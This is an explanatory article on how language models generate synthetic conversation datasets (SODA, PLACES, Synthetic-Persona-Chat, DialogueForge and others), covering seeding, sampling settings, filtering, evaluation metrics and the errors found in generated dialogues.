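# Synthetic conversation datasets written by language models: how they are generated, filtered and used for training

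## What synthetic conversation datasets are and why they are made

A synthetic conversation dataset is a collection of dialogues in which a language model wrote every speaker's lines. Researchers build these datasets mainly to train other, usually smaller, models to hold a conversation, and sometimes to test chatbots or study how people react to them. The practice took hold around 2022, when models had become good enough to write a whole exchange from a short prompt. The datasets now range from a few thousand conversations to more than a million. Many contain social talk between friends, neighbours or colleagues rather than flight bookings or requests for facts.

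### The shortage of recorded talk

Very little everyday conversation ends up as data. In *SODA*, the paper behind one of the largest synthetic datasets, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) point out that most spoken conversation goes unrecorded, and that privacy and the law rightly restrict research on text messages. Crowdsourcing, which means hiring many people online for small tasks, avoids both problems, but its cost keeps the datasets small. In *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation*, Soudani, Petcu and colleagues (2026) add that crowdsourcing adapts slowly to new domains and works poorly for emerging topics and for languages with few resources.

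Some datasets of real conversation exist. CANDOR, one of the corpora analysed in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026), holds about 1,656 open-ended video chats between strangers. *RealCompanion* (2026) offers 27,218 messages of ordinary chat with an AI companion app, full of greetings, accounts of the day and running jokes, but from only ten people. Public logs of people using general chatbots are far larger, and one contains a million conversations, but they are of limited use for social talk. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) describes them as mostly single-turn or brief, with many users trying to trip the system up, while the companies that hold richer logs seldom let outsiders see them.

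Counselling is an extreme case because the real conversations are confidential. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) lists the synthetic support corpora AugESC (65,000 dialogues), SMILECHAT (55,165) and Cactus (31,577). It argues that such generated data lack authenticity and variety, and builds on human-collected counselling dialogues instead.

### The human-written corpora used for comparison

Four older datasets, all in English, recur as the human side of the comparison, and none of them records spontaneous talk.

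The conversations in *DailyDialog* come from websites where learners practise English conversation. Li, Su and colleagues (2017) crawled these sites, removed duplicates and dialogues with three or more speakers, corrected the spelling, and kept 13,118 dialogues with an average of 7.9 turns. They wanted short conversations that stay on one topic, and they considered Switchboard, a corpus of recorded telephone calls that often run past 150 turns, too diffuse for training.

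Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) created PersonaChat, the dataset described in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, by pairing crowdworkers at random. Each worker received a persona, a short list of sentences that other workers had written to describe a character. The pairs had to play their characters and get to know each other. The dataset contains 10,907 dialogues and 162,064 utterances. Messages could have at most 15 words, and the software rejected those that copied the persona. Early participants talked about themselves too much, so the researchers told later ones to ask questions as well as answer them.

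Crowdworkers also wrote BlendedSkillTalk and Topical-Chat. BlendedSkillTalk has about 7,000 dialogues averaging 11.2 turns by Kim and colleagues' count. Topical-Chat covers subjects such as politics, science and sport. Its dialogues are the longest of the four, averaging 21.83 turns according to *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023), an early project that generated conversations from a few handwritten examples. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) uses PersonaChat and Topical-Chat as its human baselines, but acknowledges that typed exchanges between crowdworkers don't capture more complex real-world settings.

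When judges prefer synthetic conversations to "human" ones, the human ones are usually textbook dialogues or paid role-plays. Kim and colleagues call their comparison sets "human-authored artificial conversation datasets".

### How a language model writes a conversation

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the prompt sets a scene and ends with a speaker's name and a colon, the likely continuation is something that speaker would say, then the other speaker's name, then a reply. One model therefore writes both parts. Some newer projects split the parts between two models. *DeepDialogue* (Koudounas, La Quatra and Baralis, 2025) did this and found that two different models produced more coherent dialogues than one model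 talking to itself.

A turn is what one speaker says before the other takes over. In a text dataset, each turn is one message, and the speakers alternate strictly. For speech, *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) defines turns through the "floor", the recognised right to go on speaking. People pause without giving up the floor, talk over each other, and say "mm-hmm" without wanting a turn. Written dialogues generally leave these out.

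How the program picks each token affects the whole dataset. One setting, temperature (T), controls how strongly the program favours likely words. The program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If four candidate words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, setting T to 0.5 raises the most likely word to 0.83 and lowers the least likely to 0.006. Setting T to 2 lowers the most likely word to 0.43 and raises the least likely to 0.12. Raising the temperature therefore makes the text less repetitive but more likely to be nonsense.

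Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, drops the least likely words instead. The program ranks the candidates, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws from that group. With p = 0.92, the first two words in the example add up to only 0.85, so the program also keeps the third and drops the fourth. Chen and colleagues used this value, as did *Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding* (2022), which introduced the WeakDAP method.

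### From seed to trained model

Soudani and colleagues divide the production of synthetic conversation data into creating a seed, generating the turns and filtering for quality. It helps to split filtering into rule-based cleaning and judging the content, and to add the training that usually follows. An invented conversation can illustrate the whole sequence.

The seed is the material a model starts from when it generates a conversation. Here it is the sentence "Priya bent the ladder she borrowed from her neighbour Tom." It could also be a topic, a pair of personas or a few example conversations. Kim and colleagues found that a model given no context tends to write dull conversations, so some seed is necessary.

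The model generates three candidates from this seed. In the first, Priya confesses, Tom asks whether she hurt herself, she offers to pay, and he tells her the ladder was older than his children. In the second, Tom's wife joins in halfway through. In the third, the roles are reversed, and Tom apologises to Priya for bending her ladder.

The next step is cleaning, in which simple rules count speakers and turns and look for repeated lines, and safety classifiers look for harmful content. If the dataset is meant to be dyadic, with exactly two speakers, the version with Tom's wife is removed. The version with the swapped ladder passes every check because it has two speakers, a normal length and nothing offensive.

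To catch that mistake, a judge has to compare the conversation with its seed. The judge may be a person, a classifier trained on human labels or another language model. In *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used prompted models as critics to pick the best candidates for their dataset, Synthetic-Persona-Chat. In the example, a competent judge keeps only the conversation in which Priya confesses.

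For training, a program cuts that conversation into pairs, each consisting of the dialogue so far and the reply that came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make Tom's question more probable given Priya's confession, and his remark about the ladder more probable given the first three turns. The model that wrote the data is called the teacher, the model that learns from it is called the student, and the transfer of ability between them is called distillation. The student learns from any bad conversations left in the data just as effectively as from good ones.

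Some projects don't use the conversations for training. Anthis and colleagues generated conversations to measure how people perceive chatbots that act like companions. Simulating the conversations let them vary one behaviour at a time.

### The main corpora

Early synthetic datasets were mostly meant to supply large amounts of general social conversation, while later ones tend to fill particular gaps. *Conversation Chronicles* (Jang, Boo and Kim, 2023) contains series of five conversations between the same two people, set from a few hours to a couple of years apart. *SEADialogues* (Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues, 2025) was made in eight Southeast Asian languages because datasets translated from English contain foreign places and unnatural phrasing. *When2Speak* (2026) contains group conversations meant to teach a model when to join in and when to stay silent. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko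 and Schlag, 2026) keeps the requests from existing chatbot conversations but rewrites the user's messages in the style of invented people, who may type in lower case or mix languages.

| Corpus | Source | Size and kind | Teacher | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA (2022) | Kim and colleagues | 1,486,896 two-person dialogues | GPT-3.5 | Facts about everyday social life |
| PLACES (2023) | Chen and colleagues | 5,592 two-person dialogues | OPT-30B | Ten handwritten conversations and a topic list |
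| Conversation Chronicles (2023) | Jang and colleagues | 1 million sessions in 200,000 episodes | ChatGPT | SODA's narratives, relationships, time gaps |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat (2023) | Jandaghi and colleagues | 20,000 two-person dialogues | A 24-billion-parameter model | Personas expanded from PersonaChat |
| DeepDialogue (2025) | Koudounas and colleagues | 40,150 dialogues, text and speech | Nine open models | Topic area and a sequence of emotions |
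| SEADialogues (2025) | Al Kautsar and colleagues | 32,000 two-person dialogues | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | Local scenarios and personas |
| When2Speak (2026) | *When2Speak* | 16,000 group conversations | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo | Real-world source texts |
| CompanionSim (2026) | Anthis and colleagues | 2,240 user–chatbot conversations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chatbot behaviour and use case |
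| PersonaFactory (2026) | Doan and colleagues | About 1.24 million user–assistant conversations | Open models, including Gemma-4-31B | Existing chats and invented users |

SODA is still the largest entry after four years. None of the three corpora from 2026 consists of chats between two acquaintances, which were the original aim. Researchers now also use newer teacher models to help create spoken conversations. *RelayS2S* (2026) describes a corpus of 104,000 synthetic spoken conversations. GPT-5.4 wrote part of it from outlines based on human dialogue collections, including Topical-Chat and BlendedSkillTalk, so human corpora now serve as source material as well as for comparison.

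### How researchers measure the results

In a head-to-head comparison, a judge reads two conversations and picks the better one. Kim and colleagues sampled 300 dialogues from each dataset and asked judges to choose between them on six criteria: natural flow, dependence on earlier turns, consistency of topic, consistency of speaker, specificity and overall quality. The results are relative, so they depend heavily on which datasets are compared.

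With rating scales, raters score each conversation separately. Koudounas and colleagues had three annotators score overall quality from 1 to 5 and judge whether the dialogue was valid. Scales distinguish poorly between fluent texts because their scores cluster at the top. In SEADialogues, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini both average 3.00 for coherence in all eight languages, so these scores don't distinguish the two models.

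MTLD ("measure of textual lexical diversity") measures how varied a text's vocabulary is. It is the average number of words it takes for the share of different words to fall to a threshold, normally 0.72, with the count restarting each time, so a higher score means more variety. Kim and colleagues report 68.0 for SODA, 64.2 for BlendedSkillTalk, 63.0 for DailyDialog and 43.6 for PersonaChat. They attribute PersonaChat's score to its conversations being built on a few persona sentences. *ConvoGen* (2025) also found higher MTLD in generated conversations than in casual human ones. But SODA's figure is an average over single dialogues, so it would stay high even if thousands of them were nearly identical.

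Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences. For the sentence "I like tea and I like cake":

- Single words: 7 in total, 5 different, so Distinct-1 = 5/7 ≈ 0.71.
- Word pairs: 6 in total, 5 different ("I like" occurs twice), so Distinct-2 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

Because common words keep coming back, the score falls as a text grows longer, and a fair comparison needs samples of equal length.

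Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better when the text is a human reply that the model should have anticipated. Zhang and colleagues used perplexity in this way on PersonaChat, and Chen and colleagues used it to test students trained on synthetic data against human dialogues from other datasets. As a score for the generated text itself it is treacherous, since a bland and predictable conversation also has low perplexity.

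## Generating conversations from a few written examples

In few-shot prompting, a person puts a handful of examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. The examples for dialogue are whole conversations. For PLACES, a project by Chen and colleagues, the first author wrote ten short conversations in about 45 minutes, and a model used them as examples to generate 5,592 more.

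### How PLACES builds a prompt

The handwritten conversations are about everyday subjects such as travel, films, wine and grocery shopping, and the speakers are always called Alice and Bob. Each conversation has a "recipe" above it that gives the topic and a sentence or two of background. In one recipe, Alice works in finance and Bob is a musician.

To generate a conversation, a program picked three of the ten at random, together with their recipes, and added a new recipe with nothing beneath it. In shortened form, a prompt might look like this:

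1. "The following is a conversation between Alice and Bob", on the subject of relationships. Bob is newly engaged. *(Seven turns follow, in which Alice congratulates him and they compare wedding plans.)*
2. The same opening, about grocery shopping. Alice has a shopping list for Bob. *(She sends him out for bananas.)*
3. The same opening, about hobbies. Alice enjoys tennis and Bob likes soccer. *(They discuss keeping fit.)*
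4. The same opening, about pets. Alice likes cats but Bob likes dogs. *(Nothing follows.)*

OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, continued from the last line. In the conversation it wrote for the pets recipe, Bob has a dog called Hope, and Alice has just adopted a kitten called Mimi from a shelter. The recipe mentioned only cats and dogs, so the model made up the other details.

The examples also influence the length and structure of the generated conversations. The handwritten conversations average 8.1 turns and 11 words per turn, while the generated ones average 9.3 turns and 10.7 words per turn. Some conversations in both sets start in the middle or end before the goodbyes.

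To vary the subjects, Chen and colleagues borrowed the topic list of FITS, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. The list has 315 subtopics, from Italian food to Søren Kierkegaard. They wrote background for each one, so the human work took much longer than those 45 minutes. Some backgrounds are specific, such as one in which Alice wants advice on camping gear and Bob works at an outdoor shop. Others give only a general interest, such as Alice's interest in post-structuralism. The researchers noticed that more detail often led to better conversations.

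Most of the variety had to come from the subtopics, because ten example conversations make only 120 different sets of three. Each example appeared in roughly 1,700 of the 5,592 prompts.

### Ratings against human-written conversations

Chen and colleagues sampled 200 conversations from each source and asked 28 crowdworkers to rate them from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each conversation, and the median rating was its score. Besides OPT-30B, the researchers tested two smaller generators, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

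| Source | Coherent | Consistent | Natural | Interesting | On topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 4.51 | 4.57 | 4.85 | 3.44 | – |
| Topical-Chat | 4.39 | 4.87 | 4.92 | 4.55 | – |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 4.49 | 4.36 | 4.86 | 3.96 | 91% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.63 | 3.81 | 92% |
| OPT-30B (30 billion) | 4.61 | 4.63 | 4.82 | 4.13 | 95% |

OPT-30B's conversations were rated significantly more coherent than those in both human corpora, DailyDialog and Topical-Chat. They were also rated significantly more interesting than DailyDialog's, but less interesting than Topical-Chat's, whose crowdworkers had facts to talk about. Naturalness scores differed little between the sources. A score of 5 meant "as natural as two native English speakers", and DailyDialog's textbook dialogues averaged 4.85, so other sources could hardly score higher.

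Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models probably write better conversations, but their figures support this only weakly. The 20-billion-parameter model scored below the 6-billion-parameter one on all four scales, and the smallest of the three models wrote the most natural conversations. The models also came from different developers, so they differed in more than size.

The 95% on-topic rate is the best evidence that the recipes work, but raters checked only the topic, not whether the conversations used the background information in the recipe. One recipe asks for a conversation about hometowns and makes Bob a native of Austin, Texas, and Alice a New Yorker. One of the conversations OPT-30B wrote from it stays on topic but leaves out Bob's background. When Alice mentions that she has been to Austin, Bob asks whether she liked it but never says that he comes from there.

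### Do handwritten examples work better?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the ten handwritten conversations were necessary, since human-written corpora already exist. They generated conversations with OPT-30B from three kinds of example. *You Know What You Need* (2023), a version of the PLACES paper under another title, gives the full scores.

| Examples in the prompt | Coherent | Consistent | Natural | Interesting | On topic |
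|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From DailyDialog | 4.48 | 4.76 | 4.54 | 3.82 | 91% |
| From Topical-Chat | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 4.35 | 88% |
| Handwritten | 4.77 | 4.86 | 4.69 | 4.27 | 96% |

Raters scored conversations generated from handwritten examples higher on every measure than those generated from DailyDialog examples. Compared with conversations generated from Topical-Chat examples, those from handwritten examples were clearly more coherent and better at staying on topic, equally natural, and very slightly less interesting and consistent. The generated conversations partly resembled their examples. Raters found DailyDialog less interesting than Topical-Chat, and the conversations modelled on it were less interesting too.

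Keeping the total number of example turns roughly equal across prompts may have hurt Topical-Chat. Three handwritten conversations come to about 24 turns, while a single Topical-Chat conversation averages almost 22, so a prompt with Topical-Chat material had room for about one example. One example only weakly demonstrates that a conversation should follow its recipe, which could account for some of the 88%.

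The ratings also varied between experiments. OPT-30B with handwritten examples scored 4.63 for consistency in the first comparison and 4.86 in this one. That change is bigger than any rating gap between the handwritten and Topical-Chat examples, so only the larger differences deserve much weight. Writing the examples by hand still has practical advantages. It took less than an hour and gave the researchers exactly the format and length they wanted. Chatbots trained on the resulting dataset were also rated similarly to those trained on the human corpora, except that the Topical-Chat one was rated more interesting.

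### Conversations with three speakers

Chen and colleagues then added a third speaker, Claire, to the examples and recipes. In the recipe about nuts, Alice likes eating them and Claire is allergic to peanuts. The three-way conversations averaged 11.5 turns, and the speakers used similar numbers of words per turn.

Raters scored the synthetic conversations higher than excerpts from two multi-party corpora, MPC and MELD, on all six measures. For coherence, the synthetic conversations scored 4.65, MELD 3.68 and MPC 2.40. For how easily raters could tell who was speaking to whom, the scores were 4.80, 3.83 and 2.48 respectively.

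Most of that lead probably comes from the choice of conversations for comparison. In *MPC*, Shaikh, Strzalkowski and colleagues describe 14 chat-room sessions of 90 minutes each, with five people and 520 turns on average. Chen and colleagues took excerpts of 8 to 12 consecutive turns, about 2% of a session, from random points in these sessions. Anyone who starts reading a busy chat room partway through will struggle to tell who is answering whom. Some of the disorder was also deliberate, because Shaikh and colleagues wanted to study leadership and disagreement. In a few sessions, they secretly asked participants to bring up a side topic or split the group into camps.

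MELD takes its conversations from the sitcom *Friends*. The scenes were written for actors, a set and an audience, so a reader who sees only the words misses much of the humor.

Raters also scored how equally the speakers took part, and gave the synthetic conversations 4.89 out of 5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that equal participation may not be desirable. In real groups one person often dominates, and meetings usually have a leader. A dataset in which everyone always takes part equally could wrongly teach a model that this is how groups normally talk.

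*Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of speakers to between four and six and used a closer human comparison, 13,714 chats from an online forum for software problems. These chats also had four to six speakers, and each had 15 messages. Speakers in the synthetic conversations interacted with more of the others and had more back-and-forth exchanges. Troubleshooting is hardly typical group talk either, but both sets contained complete conversations of equal length.

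The prompts relied on explicit rules about the number of speakers and messages and how many people should take each side of a controversial question. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote each conversation either in one pass or turn by turn. Writing turn by turn raised the share of conversations that obeyed every rule from 20% to 78% for Qwen2.5 and from 15% to 67% for Llama 3.1, but took four to eight times as long. Two annotators rated a sample of 96 conversations and found the one-pass versions slightly more natural for both models.

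### What went wrong in PLACES

PLACES had no filtering step, so its failures show what this kind of prompting produces by itself. Among the two-person conversations that received the lowest possible rating, a 1, Chen and colleagues describe two as dull, three as unnatural and three as inconsistent. These counts are small partly because each score is the median of three ratings, so a conversation gets a 1 only if at least two raters give it a 1. The counts also leave out milder faults.

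In all three inconsistent conversations, the speakers swap roles. In one, Alice says she is trying to learn to make cheese, and Bob replies that it sounds like a lot of work. A few turns later, she asks how he learned to make cheese, and he answers that his wife taught him. The fault is easy to miss because each line is a reasonable reply to the one before. One model writes both parts, and only the preceding text links each fact to a speaker.

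Some of the generated conversations are dull. In one about Taylor Swift, the speakers keep asking each other what they think of her and agreeing that she is nice. Another, about the film-maker Ken Burns, is coherent and accurate, but the raters found it generic.

Generated conversations can drift off topic. A prompt about cotton candy produced a conversation in which Alice says her father has cancer. Bob replies that his grandmother died of it, adds that her name was John, and asks whether he can watch the Giants game instead of talking. This was the only two-person conversation that raters called completely incoherent.

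The three-speaker conversations had similar problems. In one, Alice says she has never left the country and then describes a family trip to Spain. In another, she claims that the European Union is a conspiracy to seize land, and the group makes no progress in 15 turns. Claire speaks only once in two of the conversations.

Even Chen and colleagues' error analysis misses a swap in a three-way chat about gardening. Raters called the chat completely unnatural, and the researchers attributed this to the speakers' enthusiasm, describing the conversation itself as coherent. But near the start Alice can't wait to get home and check on her own garden, and near the end she is jealous of Claire and says she would love to have a garden someday. If researchers looking for errors can overlook a contradiction within nine turns, crowdworkers probably overlook many.

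### New uses for examples

Newer chat models can write a dialogue from instructions alone, so projects now use example conversations for purposes other than showing the format. *ConvoGen* keeps replacing the example in its prompt with conversations generated earlier in the same run, so that thousands of outputs don't all imitate one original. In a test with personas from PersonaChat, this modestly increased the variety of vocabulary, raising the average MTLD score from 80.11 to 84.38.

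*GrowLoop* (2026), a system that generates test conversations for evaluating chatbots, starts from 50 conversations written by experts. One model extracts their style and rhythm, another writes new conversations using these as a guide, and a critic can send each draft back up to three times.

*A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* describes a pipeline that prompts a model with earlier conversations as examples to avoid, whereas few-shot prompts usually give examples to imitate. The pipeline keeps two small collections of these conversations for each type of scenario. One is chosen for differences in turn-taking, such as who interrupts and when, and the other for differences in meaning. The model must then write a conversation unlike those in either collection.

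### DialogueForge: starting from real openings

In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced invented examples with the openings of real conversations. Their goal also differed from that of PLACES, because they wanted to generate conversations between a person and a chatbot, in which the hard part is imitating the person.

The seeds came from two public collections, OASST1 (413 conversations) and Chatbot Arena (1,002). For each conversation, the system took the opening and inferred the user's goal. Two models then continued the conversation, with an "inquirer" playing the human user and a "responder" playing the chatbot, each receiving the whole conversation so far before writing its next turn. The researchers tried eight models as inquirer and always used GPT-4o mini as responder, so differences in the results should come from the simulated user. Conversations stopped after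 at most 6 or 12 turns.

GPT-4o evaluated the generated conversations with two tests. In UniEval, it read one conversation and judged whether the human side looked machine-written. In GTEval, it read a generated conversation alongside a real one and judged which, if either, contained AI-written human turns.

With OASST1 openings and a limit of 6 turns, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed UniEval more than 90% of the time. Real conversations passed slightly less often, so the test measures how well a conversation fits the judge's idea of a person. GTEval was much harder, and GPT-4o scored below the 45% that a small model reached after extra training.

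Longer conversations were easier to spot as machine-written. Every inquirer's UniEval pass rate fell when conversations grew from 6 to 12 turns, by 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 44 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B also did worse than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so larger models were again not always better.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, which means training them further on a specific kind of data. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They used Chatbot Arena data to train the models they would test on OASST1 openings, and vice versa. The table gives pass rates for OASST1 openings before and after training.

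| Inquirer | UniEval, 6 turns | UniEval, 12 turns | GTEval, 6 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% → 56% | 4% → 31% | 11% → 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% → 78% | 27% → 61% | 21% → 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% → 40% | 11% → 15% | 17% → 29% |

Most gains were larger in the other direction. Training on OASST1, the smaller collection, raised Mistral-7B's score on 6-turn UniEval from 23% to 69%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that OASST1's conversations are better. A small amount of good material may have helped more than a larger amount of mediocre material, as with the handwritten examples in PLACES.

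In this system, Llama-3.2-3B sometimes wrote about something unrelated to the task, and some models refused to pretend to be human. Many conversations reached the turn limit before the simulated user got what they wanted.

The bigger weakness is that no people rated the conversations. Zhu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judges and got broadly similar rankings, so they concluded that GPT-4o did not favour its own writing. But Gemini gave surprisingly high marks to Gemma-2-27B, which also comes from Google. The rankings could also be similar because all three judges make the same mistakes about how people type.

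*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with real ones, and its results were less favourable to GPT-4o. Companies train chat models to give complete, well-organised answers, whereas people leave things out, make typos and explain what they want bit by bit. Across 2,000 opening messages, GPT-4o's simulated users scored 74% on a measure of how little the messages' vocabulary overlapped with one another, against 94% for real users.

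UserLM-8b, an alternative to prompting a chat model to play the user, learned the user's side of about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations and scored 95%. Training worked better from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant. The simulator was hard to steer when the seed stated no goal, and it just repeated the details when the seed supplied all of them. A general summary of what the user wanted worked best, and GPT-4o wrote these summaries from three handwritten examples. The choice of simulator had a large effect on the conversations. As the assistant, GPT-4o completed 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when a prompted chat model played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

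## Giving each conversation its own situation or persona

A model given the same prompt repeatedly draws from the same probabilities each time. If the most likely conversation is about weekend plans, most of the output will be too. Raising the temperature adds variety but also produces more nonsense. Grounding instead changes the prompt by giving each conversation its own seed (a situation, topic or persona), so the probabilities differ between conversations. PLACES used 315 subtopics as seeds. SODA needed more than a million seeds and Synthetic-Persona-Chat needed thousands of characters, so both projects also used a model to help produce the seeds.

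### How similar are answers to the same prompt?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are to 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1. A separate model turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82, so using several teacher models may add less variety than expected.

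Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to one prompt will look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, and a simple count without embeddings also suggests that models give similar answers. Of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity, an effect grounding depends on. Neither study looked at generated dialogues.

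### From a fact to a conversation in SODA

Kim and colleagues took SODA's seeds from ATOMIC-10x, a collection of about 6.5 million facts about everyday causes and effects that West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) built for *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. Each fact is a triple made up of an event (the head), a second event or state (the tail) and the relation between them. Kim and colleagues used only the relations about people's intentions, needs, feelings and reactions. They turned each triple into a dialogue in four steps, using GPT-3.5 for all but the first. One of their examples begins with the head "PersonX moves a step closer to the goal", the relation "xNeed" and the tail "to take the first step".

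1. **Sentence.** A template turns the triple into plain English, and one of 1,000 common American names replaces "PersonX". The result is "Madeleine took the first step. Madeleine moves a step closer to the goal."
2. **Story.** GPT-3.5 rewrites this with more specific details in two or three sentences. In the new version, Madeleine gets closer to her goal with the help of her coach's encouraging words.
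3. **Speakers.** The triple mentions only one person, so Madeleine needs someone to talk to. The program shows GPT-3.5 the story and an unfinished sentence about a conversation between Madeleine and somebody else. The model completes it with "her coach". Triples that already contain a PersonX and a PersonY skip this step.
4. **Dialogue.** The final prompt contains the story, a line announcing a long conversation between the two speakers, and Madeleine's name followed by a colon. GPT-3.5 writes everything after that.

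In the dialogue, Madeleine tells her coach that she pushed herself today but isn't yet where she wants to be. The coach says she has come a long way and has more work to do. She wonders whether her training or her technique is the problem, and the coach promises that they will work it out together. They agree to meet at practice the next day.

SODA has six templates, one for each relation.

| Relation | Template | Share of SODA |
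|---|---|---|
| xReact | [Head]. Now PersonX feels [tail]. | 25% |
| xIntent | [Head] because PersonX wants [tail]. | 23% |
| xAttr | PersonX is [tail]. [Head]. | 18% |
| xEffect | [Head]. Now PersonX [tail]. | 17% |
| xWant | [Head]. Now PersonX wants [tail]. | 11% |
| xNeed | PersonX [tail in past tense]. [Head]. | 7% |

The story step matters because the triples are abstract. Kim and colleagues kept the stories short, since longer ones tended to drift from the original fact. Some stories add much more detail than others. Neither Madeleine's story nor the dialogue specifies her sport, so she and her coach discuss "training" and "technique" in general terms. Another triple contains only the fact that PersonX provides another service in order to be helpful. GPT-3.5 turned this into a story about Jabriel, who looks after people's pets while they travel. In the dialogue, Jabriel and a client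 agree on a week of cat-sitting at $30 a day, with a first visit on Friday at six.

### Cost and the test without context

Going from a triple to a dialogue cost about $0.02. Kim and colleagues generated 2.2 million conversations before filtering, so the whole run would have cost about

2,200,000 × $0.02 = $44,000.

Filters removed almost a third of the conversations, which raises the cost of each remaining one to about three cents. Ten queries took a little under two minutes. Running 2.2 million one after another would have taken up to 306 days, so the researchers must have run many at once.

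To test whether the seed situations helped, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 100 dialogues without them, using the same sampling settings as for SODA. The prompt described "a long in-depth conversation between two people" and ended with a label for the first speaker. Judges compared these dialogues with SODA's on the six usual criteria and on how interesting they were. They significantly preferred SODA on every criterion, including specificity, except natural flow, where the difference was not significant.

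Dialogues generated with context also had more varied vocabulary, with an average MTLD of 68.0 against 63.1 for those without. The gap is modest, and even the dialogues without context match DailyDialog's score. MTLD was calculated for each dialogue separately and then averaged, so it doesn't measure whether the 100 dialogues without context resembled one another, which is the main problem that adding context should solve.

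The comparison also slightly favoured SODA, whose dialogues had passed extra filters for safety and relevance. It doesn't isolate the effect of the story either, since the bare prompt also left out the speakers' names and relationship.

Some seeds specify a feeling, and Kim and colleagues checked whether this affected the emotions in the dialogues. They ran a classifier with 27 emotion labels on 10,000 utterances from each of three datasets. The two most common emotions made up 39% of the labels in DailyDialog, 31% in BlendedSkillTalk and 24% in SODA, so SODA's emotions were more evenly spread. But the SODA sample came only from conversations whose seed named a feeling, so it may not represent the other three-quarters of the dataset.

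### Expanding a set of personas

Synthetic-Persona-Chat gives each conversation two characters instead of a situation. It started from the 4,723 persona sentences in PersonaChat, such as "I am a pharmacist" and "I have a doberman". Jandaghi and colleagues wanted both more sentences and new kinds. Asking a model for more would probably have produced a lot of sentences about jobs and pets, so they first had a model work out which questions the existing sentences answer.

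The program first sorted the sentences into clusters. It used BERT, an older language model, to make an embedding of each sentence. Each sentence began as its own cluster, and the program merged similar clusters until no two had an average cosine similarity above 0.1. "I am a doctor" and "I am a truck driver" should end up in the same cluster because both state an occupation.

Next, the program picked three sentences from each cluster and asked a language model for the most specific question they all answer. For a cluster of occupations, that question is "What is your job?" The program then showed the model five questions from the growing list and asked for more like them, to reach subjects that PersonaChat's writers had not thought of. This technique, called bootstrapping, uses a model's output as part of its next prompt. It added questions such as "What are your talents?" and "What is your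 hair color?" After 100 rounds, the list contained 188 questions, fewer than the 323 clusters in PersonaChat, presumably because many clusters led to the same question.

The model then wrote new persona sentences by answering the questions. Each prompt contained five random persona sentences, an instruction to imagine being that person, and one of the 188 questions. The answer had to be a single short sentence beginning with "I" or "My". The program discarded the answer if its embedding was too close to that of an existing sentence. Otherwise it added the answer to the collection for possible use in later prompts.

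Jandaghi and colleagues also tried the method on a second collection, taken from the boxes in which Wikipedia's 1,000 most active editors describe themselves. Here the model generated a question about the first album a person bought and answered it with *The Miseducation of Lauryn Hill*.

| | PersonaChat | After expansion | Wikipedia | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona sentences | 4,723 | 10,371 | 8,768 | 18,293 |
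| Clusters | 323 | 553 | 408 | 986 |
| Distance between clusters | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.850 |
| Average sentence length | 7.65 | 15.9 (new only) | 10.45 | 15.2 (new only) |

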